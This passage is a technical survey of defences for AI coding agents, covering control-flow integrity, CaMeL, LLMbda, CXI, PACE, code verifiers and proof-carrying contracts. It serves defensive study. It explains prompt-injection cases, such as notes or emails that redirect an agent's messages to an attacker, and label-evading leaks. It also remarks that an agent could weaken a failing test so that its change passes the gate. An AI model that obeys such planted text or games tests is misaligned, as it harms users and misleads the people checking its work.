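Abadi and colleagues illustrate this with a program that sorts two lists. Its function `sort2` calls a general function, `sort`, twice. The first time it supplies a pointer to `lt`, which tests whether one number is less than another, and the second time a pointer to `gt`, which tests whether it is greater. Suppose the program also contains `system`, a C library function that runs a shell command, and never calls it through a pointer. With each function as one node, the graph looks like this:

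| Jump | Kind of edge | Label at the destination |
|---|---|---|
| `sort2` calls `sort` | Forward, with a fixed destination | None needed |
| `sort` calls `lt` or `gt` | Forward, through a pointer | 17 |
| `lt` or `gt` returns to `sort` | Backward | 23 |
| `sort` returns to `sort2` | Backward | 55 |
| `sort` calls `system` | Not in the graph | None |

On a normal run, the pointer in `sort` holds the address of `lt`. The check finds 17 at that address, so the call goes ahead. If an attacker uses a memory bug to replace the address with that of `system`, the check doesn't find 17, and the program stops before any shell command runs.

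The labels are less exact for returns. `sort2` calls `sort` from two places, and both carry the return label 55. An attacker who changes the return address during the first call can send execution to the point after the second, so the second list never gets sorted. A shadow stack, which is a protected second copy of the return addresses, prevents this. The program either returns to the address in the copy or compares the two addresses and stops if they differ.

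The design assumes an attacker who can change all of the program's data at any time. The labels don't need to be secret, but the design requires W^X, because an attacker who could write to code could erase a check, and one who could execute data could put the label 17 in front of new instructions. Abadi and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement is a problem for programs that generate code while running, but argue that most software is "rather static".

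### Overhead and hardware support

The original CFI system increased the running time of a standard set of benchmark programs by 16% on average, ranging from zero to 45%. Adding a protected shadow stack raised the average to 21%. None of the attacks succeeded in 18 buffer-overflow tests, which Abadi and colleagues had extended to include code reuse.

Processors now help keep execution on permitted paths. Intel's Control-flow Enforcement Technology (CET), which first appeared in its Tiger Lake chips in 2020, provides a hardware shadow stack and indirect branch tracking. When tracking is on, a computed call or jump must land on a special marker instruction, or the processor raises an exception. Arm's equivalent of indirect branch tracking is branch target identification.

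Intel's marker is the same everywhere, so it works like a graph with only one label. `sort` could call any marked function, not just `lt` and `gt`. Abadi and colleagues argued that even one label is useful because it stops jumps into the middle of functions. Many of the accidental fragments that return-oriented programming uses are located there.

Arm's pointer authentication protects the stored address instead of the destination. The processor computes a short signature from the address and a secret key, stores it in unused bits of the pointer, and checks the signature before using the pointer. *Cryptographically Enforced Control Flow Integrity* (Mashtizadeh, Bittau and colleagues, 2014) describes a similar scheme built in software for Intel processors. Each signature also covered the place where the pointer was stored, so an attacker couldn't copy a valid pointer to another location, but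 could still put an old pointer back where it had been. Web servers using the scheme handled 3% to 18% fewer ordinary requests.

Arm's signatures usually have fewer than 16 bits, which leaves fewer than 65,536 possibilities. A wrong guess normally crashes the program. In 2022, however, researchers at MIT showed that an attacker could test guesses on Apple's M1 and several other chips without causing a crash, a flaw that only new hardware can fully fix.

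### Attacks that stay on the graph

A control-flow graph has to include every jump the program might need, but the tools that draw it can't work out exactly which ones those are. Burow and colleagues describe a program that calls one function if a number is zero and another otherwise, both through the same pointer. A simple analysis allows either function at both calls. CFI systems typically report removing more than 99% of possible destinations, but Burow and colleagues say the rest are often enough for an attack.

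An attacker can exploit this slack by corrupting data so that the program follows permitted edges to a harmful result, a technique known as control-flow bending. If the attacker replaces the pointer to `lt` with one to `gt`, every label still matches and the list comes out in reverse order. More powerful permitted functions can do more harm. Mashtizadeh and colleagues describe a pointer that can lead to either a read or a write function. CFI stops an attacker from redirecting it to `execve`, which starts a program, but not from turning a read into a write. A more detailed graph would leave fewer choices, but a graph fixed in advance can't determine which of two legitimate destinations is right for the current input.

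Data-only attacks change or read a program's data without changing any of its jumps. If a program stores the name of a command it is about to run, an attacker can replace the name and let the program continue normally. The Heartbleed flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library let attackers read a server's private key from memory without diverting the program.

Abadi and colleagues concede that CFI would not have stopped Nimda, a worm that started `cmd.exe`, the Windows command shell, by exploiting errors in how servers interpreted web addresses. The servers already had a legitimate path for starting programs, and the worm used it to start the wrong program. In PaX's classification, CFI blocks many attacks that run existing code out of its original order, but it does little against attacks that keep that order and supply harmful data.

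### CFI in the interpreter and the harness

Much of the software a coding agent relies on is native code written in C or C++, including Node.js and the usual Python interpreter. Burow and colleagues note that programs in memory-safe languages generally don't need CFI, but many depend on virtual machines and libraries that do. If the date package in the repair job contained a script that exploited a memory bug in Node.js, CFI might stop the script from taking over the process.

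Restricting execution to permitted paths is most useful when the interpreter lets a script do less than the process can, as in a browser. Node.js normally lets a script read the user's files and start other programs, so a malicious package seldom needs to exploit a memory bug.

Control-flow integrity (CFI) does not restrict a script that runs as written. The interpreter carries out each operation in the script by jumping to its own code for that operation, and the interpreter's control-flow graph includes these jumps whatever the script does.

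The same limitation applies to a coding agent's harness, which needs a permitted path from reading the model's request to starting a shell. Nimda had to exploit a parsing error to reach such a path, but the harness provides one on purpose. CFI can stop an attacker from using a memory bug to jump past the harness's permission check, but it doesn't affect which commands the check approves.

### From permitted jumps to permitted actions

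Abadi and colleagues suggested that a program with a protected record of its past jumps could enforce rules about order, such as letting one function run only after another, or no more often than another. A harness could apply similar rules to tool calls. In the repair job, it might let the agent read the issue report, edit the function, run the tests and propose a commit, but give it no permitted path to a tool that sends email.

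As with CFI, someone has to fix this graph ahead of time. If the model creates the graph after reading the stranger's report, the stranger can influence which actions the graph permits.

*Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (Alam, Islam and colleagues, 2026) uses the idea more loosely. Its filter ranks the parts of a prompt, with system instructions first, followed by the developer's text, the user's text and retrieved documents. It then searches the user's text and the documents for phrases meant to override higher-ranked instructions, and for text that imitates a system message. It blocks the override attempts and can remove the markers that make text look like a system message.

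The filter caught all 100 attacks in the researchers' own test set and let through all 50 harmless requests. But it matches patterns, so a differently worded instruction might get through. The test measured only the filter's decisions, not how a model behaved afterwards. The filter also doesn't control which actions an agent takes. Alam and colleagues caution that CFI inspired their work but is not a theory that transfers directly to prompts.

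### CaMeL

CaMeL is closer to the original idea because it fixes the agent's program before any untrusted text arrives. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL builds on Willison's Dual LLM pattern from 2023, which divides an agent's work between two models. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools.

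The division fixes the order of actions but not the data they use. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks the agent to send Bob a document, when Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, so an instruction hidden in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. As in a data-only attack on a conventional program, the agent then carries out exactly the planned steps, but it sends the document to the attacker.

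CaMeL therefore tracks data as well as fixing the steps. Willison explains how it handles a request to find Bob's address in the user's latest email and remind him about a meeting:

1. The privileged model receives only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
2. A custom interpreter runs this program and keeps a record of where each value came from. It treats the email as untrusted.
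3. The program gives the email to the quarantined model, which has to return an email address and nothing else.
4. The interpreter treats the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter applies the policy for the email tool. If the address is one the user already trusts, the reminder goes out. If not, the interpreter can ask the user.

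An instruction hidden in the email can change the address, but it can't add a step to the program.

This kind of tracking is called information-flow control. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, illustrate it with two labels, U for untrusted and S for secret. A value can have either label, both or neither, and a result takes on all the labels of the values that went into it:

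label(*a* combined with *b*) = label(*a*) ∪ label(*b*).

If an agent combines a stranger's text, labelled {U}, with a password, labelled {S}, the result is labelled {U, S}. A policy can then block anything labelled S from leaving the company, or prevent anything labelled U from determining who receives a message.

Most published tests of such systems use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in settings such as banking and workplace chat, and 629 attack cases. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an agent without defences. None of the attacks succeeded that CaMeL is meant to stop. CaMeL used nearly three times as much model input and output as the undefended agent. It doesn't try to prevent harm that consists only of text,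 such as a misleading summary.

CaMeL's developers don't consider prompt injection fully solved. Users have to write and maintain the policies, and they may start approving everything if the interpreter sends them too many approval requests.

### Labels that miss a leak

CaMeL's developers also found ways to leak information past their own labels, and Garby and colleagues give another example, in which an attacker wants to learn whether an account balance exceeds a threshold. CaMeL blocks a program that checks the balance and then sends an email directly, because the decision to send depends on a secret. The attacker can avoid this block with two extra variables, here called `tmp` and `rich`, which both start as true and have no labels.

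| Step in the program | If the balance is high | If the balance is low |
|---|---|---|
| If the balance is high, set `tmp` to false | `tmp` becomes false and gets the label S | The program skips this step, and `tmp` stays true without a label |
| If `tmp` is true, set `rich` to false | The program skips this step, and `rich` stays true without a label | `rich` becomes false without a label |
| If `rich` is true, send the email | The email goes out | No email goes out |

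Whether the email arrives reveals the secret, but `rich` never gets the label S. CaMeL labels a variable when the program assigns it a value, and in the case that matters the program skips the assignment. If the label marked untrusted text instead of secrets, the same trick could let a stranger choose a value that the system still treated as trusted.

The second leak is outside the interpreter. If a policy blocks a program, an ordinary loop, which CaMeL doesn't track, tries again. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit (a yes-or-no answer). An attacker who can cause enough retries can recover the whole secret.

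Garby and colleagues also object that CaMeL hard-codes the separation between its two models and has no general proof that its tracking is sound. FIDES, a related system that also labels data, has a soundness proof, but only for one fixed form of agent loop.

Garby and colleagues' alternative is LLMbda, a small programming language in which every value has a label and every operation passes labels on. A program can start a separate conversation with a model or clear the current one, so its author decides what to isolate. Marking a value as trusted requires an explicit `endorse` command, which a reviewer can find. Garby and colleagues proved in Lean, a proof-checking language, that secret inputs can't affect public results, though an observer might still learn something from whether the program finishes. The proof covers agents that generate code and run it.

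On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda did about as well as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. Turning the checks on halved CaMeL's success rate on these tasks, so the small overall drop from 84% to 77% is a poor estimate of the drop for a particular kind of task. Attacks on the LLMbda agent succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs.

### When the plan depends on the repository

An agent can plan how to send a reminder without reading the email that contains the address, but it has to read code before it can plan a repair. In the repair job, strangers may have written the issue report, the packages and parts of the source, so CaMeL's privileged model should not be given any of this material.

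The privileged model could still write a fixed program that reads the report, gets a patch from the quarantined model, applies it and runs the tests. But the patch could contain any code and the tests would run it, so an attacker wouldn't need to add a step to the program. The fixed program would be little more than the ordinary agent loop, because the untrusted patch would contain all the important decisions.

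Labels don't solve this problem either. Narisetty and colleagues relate them to the Biba model, a 1970s set of rules for protecting data from improper changes. Under one version of these rules, a program that reads less trusted data drops to that level of trust and can no longer authorise more trusted actions. A coding agent would drop as soon as it read the issue report, and everything it wrote afterwards would be labelled untrusted. Even a correct repair would get this label, so the labels would not show which edits were good and which were harmful.

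Narisetty and colleagues say the deepest open problem for these defences is tasks that require the agent to act on untrusted content. The usual answer is to ask the user, which has all the weaknesses of human approval. Another is to give the agent less freedom. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper whose designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. This may be acceptable for an email assistant, but people use coding agents because they can handle tasks nobody planned in advance.

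LLMbda removes part of the difficulty because the program doesn't have to be complete at the start. An agent can read a file, generate more code and run it while LLMbda keeps the labels up to date. The patch is still labelled untrusted, though, and someone has to decide whether to endorse it.

The label is still useful at the sandbox boundary. The narrower form of W^X forbids anything with more authority than the agent from running what the agent can write. An untrusted patch can therefore run freely inside the sandbox and needs an endorsement only when it leaves, so the user doesn't have to approve every edit.

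### Checking who authorised the effect

A different approach is to let untrusted text influence what the agent proposes, but check the authority for each action just before it takes effect. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes one such system, CXI. The model may read the whole repository, but it can act only through a gate it doesn't control.

CXI treats an action as a form with separate fields. The protected fields are those that can change the effect, such as the tool, the file path, the recipient and whether someone has approved the action. The main rule is

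*W* ↛ *X* unless *W* → *D* → *X*.

*W* is text that an attacker could have written or influenced, *X* is a protected field, and *D* is an authorised release. A release is a narrow value that trusted code has checked for use in one particular field.

A log from a failed build may include the name of the file that caused the failure. Trusted code can confirm that the name is a valid path in the repository and release it for use in the file-path field. Text in the log still can't determine which tool the agent uses, and the model can't copy the word "approved" from the log into the approval field. The agent may quote the log in a comment, but the quotation counts as untrusted text again if another agent reads it.

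The rule covers choices influenced by untrusted text as well as content copied from it. If a stranger's text led the model to choose a tool, that choice is untrusted even if the tool's name is on a trusted list.

A patch needs separate treatment because its contents are supposed to depend on the issue report. Santos-Grueiro accepts this dependence but doesn't treat it as permission to apply the patch. CXI first works out exactly what the patch would do to the repository. The result includes the starting commit, every affected path, the old and new contents, and any changes to file permissions or links. Trusted code called a validator then allows or rejects these changes. The validator for repository patches rejects, among other things, changes outside the permitted paths, new install hooks, and changes that disable the project's automated checks.

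CXI records the approved effect as a hash, which Santos-Grueiro calls an exact-effect commitment. The approval is canceled if the patch changes or is applied to a different starting commit. OpenClaw similarly ties approval to one script, but CXI ties it to the resulting change in the whole repository.

The action also needs a single-use permission from the gate, so a misleading log can't make the agent repeat a write to a production system. The gate refuses to run the action unless the fields, the effect and the permission all refer to the same action.

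In the repair job, the issue report could still lead the agent to the date package. Trusted code might check the package's name against an approved registry and release it for use in the dependency field. The package's install hook would need separate approval.

### Results on 400 repository tasks

Santos-Grueiro tested CXI on 400 repository episodes, each a single attempt by a model at a coding task. None ended in an unauthorised execution, and 231 ended with the task safely completed.

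| Outcome | Episodes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent completed the task safely | 231 | 58% |
| CXI could not parse the model's output | 73 | 18% |
| CXI could parse the output, but the effect had no authorisation | 61 | 15% |
| The authorised action ran, but did not complete the task | 35 | 9% |

The 169 unsuccessful episodes failed for different reasons. Many of the 73 in the second row might succeed with better formatting. The 61 without authorisation may include harmful patches and useful ones that the policy was too narrow to allow. In the other 35, the gate functioned correctly, but the model's work was inadequate.

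The 134 episodes in the second and third rows never reached execution, so the safety result is based only on the other 266. If these were independent trials with the same risk, zero failures would still be compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 1.1%, at 95% confidence. An attacker might succeed more often, since attackers don't choose their cases at random.

"Unauthorised" also has a narrow meaning here, because CXI counts even a harmful patch as authorised if the validator approves it. An agent could weaken the failing test in the repair job without leaving the permitted paths or adding a hook, and the gate might well let the change through. In a separate review of 40 finished tasks, 29 passed every check of the result, and 11 needed human review for problems such as missing tests.

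In another experiment, models given adversarial cases proposed an unauthorised value 196 times out of 300. Explaining the policy in the prompt reduced this to 67, and the gate blocked all the unauthorised proposals. Santos-Grueiro also compared CXI with three simpler designs on 20 attack cases. The simpler designs each stopped between 8 and 12, and CXI stopped all 20.

The policies in these tests covered 24 kinds of action with 149 fields, and an audit of the first versions found 18 problems, nine of them severe. In some cases, the policy treated text as harmless data when it could change an action's effect. A team with its own tools would have to write similar policies and could make similar mistakes.

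The shell is the hardest part of a coding agent to control. CXI doesn't run raw commands that come from untrusted text. Trusted code must construct the command, and a sandbox policy must limit the process it starts. CXI can approve `npm test`, but its gate doesn't monitor the system calls the test then makes. Santos-Grueiro claims protection only for actions that go through the gate.

### Checking at the last moment

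*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also checks effects just before they happen, and explains why reviewing a tool beforehand may not be enough. It describes two email skills with identical code, which sends whatever text the model supplies. One skill's instructions tell the model to use a fixed template, while the other's tell it to include a password. A reviewer who examined only the code would have to treat both alike, but the message the agent is about to send shows the difference.

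PACE compares an action's proposed effect with what the user's request authorises, and checks whether untrusted or secret data could have influenced the action. Li and colleagues tested it on eight benchmarks with three model families. PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14 more. Its task completion rate was at most three percentage points below that of an undefended agent.

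The tested version differs from the one with the mathematical guarantee. It can restore a call that one of its two checks blocked, and it can repair a call without rechecking it. The benchmark results therefore don't measure the stricter version, which might block more attacks but also more legitimate work.

### Attackers who know the defence

Most results for these systems come from attacks that predate the defence. Narisetty and colleagues warn that testing this way has misled the field before. Twelve earlier defences relied on the model or on detecting malicious text, and most had reported attack success rates near zero. When researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

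Narisetty and colleagues ran an adaptive test on Progent, a system that checks each tool call against rules about permitted tools and inputs. They used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and repeated the experiment three times. The table gives the average share of attacks that succeeded.

| AgentDojo setting | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
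| Workplace chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did no better overall than the standard one. But it was a single, hand-written attack, and Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that the low figure may be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence. The office tasks can't show whether Progent works, because no attack succeeded on them even without it. With the defence, the share of tasks completed under the standard attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls for each task.

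Li and colleagues ran a small adaptive search against PACE with 30 targets, all of them actions the user had not authorised. None of the attempts succeeded.

Neither test covers an attacker who stays within the permitted actions, as in control-flow bending. Narisetty and colleagues name this as the next experiment. Such attacks matter especially for coding agents, because an agent permitted to edit files and run tests can use those actions to run almost any program an attacker might want.

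## Checking generated code before it runs

A verifier is a program that examines code before it runs and rejects any code it can't show to be safe in a defined sense. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the code, so it applies equally to scripts from strangers, users and models. This suits coding agents, whose output often combines material from all three. But a verifier checks code only against the definition of safety someone has written for it, and most existing definitions are narrow.

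### Confining machine code

Software fault isolation modifies untrusted machine code so that its memory accesses and jumps stay inside a region set aside for it within a process's memory. *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues, 1993) introduced the technique for modules that work together so closely that putting each in its own process would be too slow.

Google's Native Client let browsers run machine code from websites by checking it first. *Native Client* (Yee, Sehr and colleagues, 2009) describes a modified compiler that produces code in a restricted form and a validator in the browser that checks the result. The browser doesn't have to trust the compiler, because the validator rejects any code that isn't in that form.

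A validator that read x86 code from the beginning could miss the accidental instructions that return-oriented programming reaches by jumping into the middle of intended ones. Native Client's rules make such jumps impossible:

- The code can't change once it is in memory.
- No instruction may cross a 32-byte boundary.
- Every computed jump must first set the last five bits of its destination to zero, which rounds the address down to a multiple of 32. A jump to address 1047 (in hexadecimal) goes to 1040 instead.
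- Every jump with a fixed destination must lead to an instruction that the validator has already found.

The processor can therefore run only instructions that the validator has examined, and the validator rejects any that make system calls. The validator had fewer than 600 C statements, few enough for people to review thoroughly. Yee and colleagues considered Native Client ideal for pure computation. They considered it unsuitable for code that must start processes, open files directly or use the network freely, and a coding agent's tests often do all three.

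A newer system for ARM processors, Lightweight Fault Isolation, gives each program a region of 4 gigabytes, or 2³² bytes. Before the program uses an address *a*, it has to compute

address = *base* + (*a* mod 2³²),

where *base* is the start of the region. Whatever *a* is, the result lies inside. The verifier only has to compare each instruction with a list of permitted ones.

That list can contain mistakes. Sotoudeh and Yedidia (2025), in *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System*, report that earlier versions permitted instructions that changed registers, the processor's small storage slots, in unexpected ways. They checked all 2³² instruction codes, using a solver to prove that no permitted instruction could break out of the region. The check took about 20 hours on a 160-core machine for each of two versions of the system and found no bugs in the final verifier.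 The proof doesn't cover the runtime, the trusted software that carries out the program's requests to draw on the screen or send data. *Verified Software-Based Fault Isolation* (2013) describes an earlier proof of the same kind for a Native Client checker.

### WebAssembly validation

WebAssembly is a low-level code format that compilers can produce from languages such as C and Rust. Watt writes in *Mechanising and Verifying the WebAssembly Specification* that its designers meant it to replace formats including Native Client. In *Bringing the Web Up to Speed with WebAssembly*, Rossberg, Titzer and colleagues (2018) set out to meet requirements that included efficient validation.

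Validation checks types. For example, an instruction that adds two 32-bit whole numbers has to receive two such numbers. If the code before it would supply a fraction, the browser rejects the whole module, which is WebAssembly's equivalent of a program file. Memory addresses depend on values that aren't known until the module runs, so the browser checks them at run time and stops the module if an address is out of bounds.

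WebAssembly's *Type Soundness* states that a valid module can read and write only the memory it defines. Watt wrote a machine-checked proof that the type system is sound. W3C's *WebAssembly Specification* adds that a program compiled from an unsafe language can still corrupt its own data. For example, a buffer overflow in a C program can still overwrite a neighbouring variable. The damage stays in the module, which may then give wrong answers.

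A module also can't make system calls. It can call only the functions that the program running it supplies, known as imports. A module with no imports can compute and return a result, but it can't open a file. It can still run forever, because validation doesn't limit how much work it does.

### The eBPF verifier on two short programs

Linux lets users load small programs, in a format called eBPF, into the kernel to filter network packets or trace what the system is doing. These programs run with the kernel's authority, so the kernel verifies each one before accepting it.

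*eBPF verifier*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, describes how the kernel checks a program in two steps. The first step examines the program's structure and rejects, for example, instructions that no path can reach. The second follows the possible paths from the first instruction, simulating each instruction and recording what every register could contain. It stops following a path if it has already accepted a more general case at the same point. The documentation still says that the first step rejects loops, but current kernels accept a loop if the verifier can follow it to its end.

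The following two programs look up an entry in a map, which is a table of keys and values, and set the entry to zero. The second program leaves out one check. `r0`, `r1`, `r2` and `r10` are registers, and `r10` points to the program's stack.

| Instruction | What the verifier records | Program with the check | Program without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store the key 0 on the stack, 8 bytes below `r10` | These 8 bytes now have a value | Accepted | Accepted |
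| Set `r2` to `r10` minus 8 | `r2` points to the key | Accepted | Accepted |
| Set `r1` to the map | `r1` points to a map | Accepted | Accepted |
| Call the lookup function | The arguments have the right types, and `r0` is either a pointer to the entry or null, meaning no entry | Accepted | Accepted |
| If `r0` is null, jump to the exit | On the path that continues, `r0` must point to an entry | Accepted | Missing |
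| Write 0 to the address in `r0` | The write needs a pointer that can't be null | Accepted | Rejected |
| Set `r0` to 0 and exit | `r0` has a value to return | Accepted | Not reached |

The verifier rejects the second program and logs `R0 invalid mem access 'map_value_or_null'`. It would do so even if another program always created the entry first, because the second program's own code doesn't guarantee that the entry exists.

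The verifier similarly uses comparisons to narrow the range of values a number can have. If a program tests whether a value is greater than 8, the verifier records a minimum of 9 on the path where the test succeeds and a maximum of 8 on the path where it fails. It can use these limits to decide whether the program may add the value to an address. It also restricts each type of program to its own set of kernel functions.

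When the Linux kernel rejects an eBPF program that an agent wrote, it returns a message explaining why, which the agent can use to fix the program. Developers reworked these messages in August 2026 to point to the relevant source lines and explain more of what led to the error, according to the kernel's *History log of /linux/kernel/bpf/diagnostics.h* (2026).

### Proof-carrying code

The eBPF verifier has to work out for itself that a program is safe, so it rejects safe programs whose safety it can't establish. Proof-carrying code gives this work to the code's producer. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, describe the procedure:

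1. The consumer, such as an operating system's kernel, publishes a safety policy.
2. The producer computes from the code a logical statement which, if true, means that the code obeys the policy.
3. The producer finds a proof of the statement and sends it with the code.
4. The consumer computes the statement again, checks the proof and runs the code only if the proof is valid.

In their example, the kernel has a table whose entries each contain a tag and, 8 bytes later, some data. A user's code receives the address *p* of one entry. It may read both parts but may change the data only if the tag isn't zero. The kernel guarantees that

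readable(*p*) and readable(*p* + 8) and (if tag ≠ 0, then writable(*p* + 8)).

A program that reads the tag, stops if it is zero and otherwise writes the data produces the statement

readable(*p*) and (if tag ≠ 0, then writable(*p* + 8)).

This follows directly from the guarantee. If the code didn't test the tag, the statement would require writable(*p* + 8) in every case. The producer couldn't prove that, because it doesn't follow from the guarantee.

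Code sent with a proof that it obeys a policy does not need a signature. If someone alters the code on the way, the statement to be proved usually changes and the old proof fails. If the proof still works, the altered code also obeys the policy. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) contrasts this with cryptographic signatures, which depend on personal authority even though trusted people can make mistakes or act maliciously.

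Necula and Lee tested the method on network packet filters written by hand in machine instructions. Checking a filter's proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filter then ran without further checks. Necula reports that the filters were ten times as fast as equivalent ones in the interpreted language that kernels commonly used.

Finding the proofs was harder. It was automatic for these short filters, but Necula and Lee called automating it one of the most serious obstacles to wider use. Loops cause much of the difficulty, because the producer has to find a fact that stays true on every pass through the loop. Necula doubted the approach would scale to programs of realistic size and hoped compilers would generate proofs along with the code.

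### Properties a checker can establish

These systems differ in the properties they guarantee:

| Checker | Memory | Calls to other software | Amount of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native Client | The module's own region | Only the runtime's services | No limit |
| WebAssembly | Only what the module defines | Only its imports | No limit, unless the program running it sets one |
| eBPF verifier | Only through valid pointers, within bounds | Only functions permitted for that type of program | Every path has to end |
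| Proof-carrying code | Whatever the policy says | Whatever the policy says | Whatever the policy says |

No checker can decide such properties correctly for every program. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will delete a certain file. Take any program *Q* that can't touch files, and write a new program that runs *Q* and then deletes the file. The new program deletes the file only if *Q* finishes, so the checker's result would also show whether *Q* finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for all programs.

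Sotoudeh and Yedidia note that it is impossible in general to decide whether arbitrary machine code stays in its memory region. Practical verifiers therefore reject some safe programs. Theirs accepts only forms of code known to be safe, and a compiler can usually rewrite a program into one of these forms.

Checking whether code does what the user wanted is harder, because rejecting doubtful programs doesn't help if nobody has defined the goal. A verifier can compare a program with a specification, which states precisely what the program must do, but a request such as "Fix the date problem" isn't precise enough to be one.

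### SafeJIT's theorem

SafeJIT, the JavaScript engine that Ebner presented in November 2026, is a recent example of how much a proof can cover and what it can leave out. Its theorem concerns the finished machine code, which runs in a mathematical model of a Linux process. The model has no next step for a process that has crashed. In outline, the theorem says:

for every starting state *s* and every state *c* that the process can reach from *s*, either the process has exited at *c* or it can take another step.

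The starting states include every JavaScript program a user could supply, every command-line option and every arrangement of files. The engine therefore never executes an illegal instruction, never uses memory in a way its permissions forbid and never makes a malformed system call. Necula and Lee defined safety similarly, using a model of the processor that stops if a program breaks the rules.

Because SafeJIT includes a JIT compiler, the theorem has to cover machine code that doesn't exist until a script runs. The proof has two parts. The first shows that a model of the compiler, written in Lean, produces safe code for every well-formed function and every record of the types seen so far. The second shows that the real compiler produces exactly the same code as the model.

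SafeJIT has about 6,500 lines of C and about 485,000 lines of Lean proofs, which cover its versions for RISC-V and x86-64 processors. AI agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 wrote both the engine and the proofs in four weeks, guided by one researcher. The proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years. The comparison is rough, because the two projects proved different things and person-years measure labor while the four weeks are calendar time. Still, 75 lines of proof for each line of C would have been too much work for people to write.

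The researcher sent about 180 prompts, of which 68 were some version of "Excellent work, please continue!" Other prompts mattered more. On the fifth day, for example, the researcher noticed that the agents weren't using separation logic, a standard method for reasoning about memory, and had them convert about 28,000 lines of proof to it. The researcher didn't need to read most of the proofs because Lean checks them, but someone still had to examine the theorem's wording and the assumptions behind it.

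The theorem covers safety but not correctness. SafeJIT could add two numbers wrongly or run forever without violating it. It could also write the wrong data to a file, provided the system call was well formed. A coding agent's user would care about all of these failures.

### Errors in the trusted model

The first proof missed two bugs in SafeJIT because its model of Linux contained the same mistakes as the code. The model left out the processor's instruction cache, where old instructions can remain after a JIT compiler has written new ones. SafeJIT sent Linux a request to clear the cache but didn't check whether it had succeeded. In the model, Linux also placed all memory below a certain address, which isn't true of every RISC-V system. SafeJIT cuts addresses down to 48 bits, so it could have used the wrong memory if an address didn't fit.

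When the researcher asked for a critical review, an agent based on a different AI model found both assumptions within minutes. After the agents corrected the formal model, the proofs failed, and the failures showed which code needed fixing. Ebner recommends making such reviews routine.

SafeJIT suggests that verification is now more often limited by the specification, including the model of the surrounding system, than by the proof. The evidence is still limited, since SafeJIT is small, supports only part of JavaScript and was designed to be easy to verify. Safety from crashes is also unusually easy to specify, because it applies to every program and doesn't require a formal definition of JavaScript. Few of the changes people ask coding agents to make come with such a clear specification.

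### A proof with every tool call

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, apply Necula's division of labour to an agent's actions. The user, or two parties who want to do business, agree on a contract in a formal language. The agent works as usual but attaches a Lean proof to each tool call, showing that the call complies with the contract. It may use a separate model or an automated tool to find the proof. A program called the Airlock works out what the agent has to prove, checks the proof and carries out the call only if the proof is valid.

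Their example is a family that hires a travel agency's agent. Spending may not exceed €2,000, each hotel needs a rating of at least 7, and the passport may go only to the consulate. When the agent tries to book a room for €900 in a hotel rated 8, it has to prove that

0 + 900 ≤ 2,000 and 8 ≥ 7.

A second booking for €1,200 would bring the total to €2,100, so no valid proof could exist. The same is true if the agent follows an instruction in an email to send the passport to another address. The Airlock doesn't need to detect the injection, because the contract rules out the action regardless of why the agent attempts it.

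Languages with built-in checks, such as LLMbda and CaMeL's restricted form of Python, track how data flows between steps. A proof-carrying contract can state other conditions, such as a total budget, and lets the agent choose how to meet them. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the conditions hold for every agent, even a malicious one, if the Airlock and the tool descriptions are correct.

The contract itself can still be wrong. No formula determines whether a hotel suits a family, so the parties agree to treat an "expert" rating as true. The expert here is a particular model with a particular prompt, which rates hotels from photographs and reviews. If a dishonest review misleads it into giving a hotel an 8, the proof will still be valid even if the hotel is terrible.

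Coding agents pose a further difficulty because a tool that runs tests can do whatever the tests do, so it can't be described as briefly as a booking tool. Its description would have to cover every possible program, or the agent would have to prove something about the program being run. In practice, the easiest thing to prove is that the program runs inside a certain sandbox.

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes that agents attach a short cryptographic certificate to some or all of their actions. The certificate shows that an action satisfies an agreed rule, which someone still has to write. The recipient can check the certificate without repeating the agent's computation and, if the parties wish, without seeing the private data behind it. For example, a company might use one to confirm that a payment is within a limit without revealing the account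 balance.

### An agent that runs only WebAssembly

A harness can require code to be in a format it can check, instead of requiring a proof. One prototype coding agent can read and edit files but has no shell. To run anything, it has to write a program in Rust, compile it to WebAssembly and run the module in Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly outside a browser.

A module has no network access and can reach only the folders the agent names in its request. The harness can therefore reject a request for a folder outside the workspace without examining the Rust code. Unlike a log of shell commands, the log also records which folders each run could have changed.

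Wasmtime stops a module when it uses up its instruction budget, which is 20 billion WebAssembly instructions per run by default. The same module with the same input stops at the same instruction every time, whereas the stopping point under a time limit would depend on how busy the computer was. A module that has to update two files may still run out of instructions after updating only the first.

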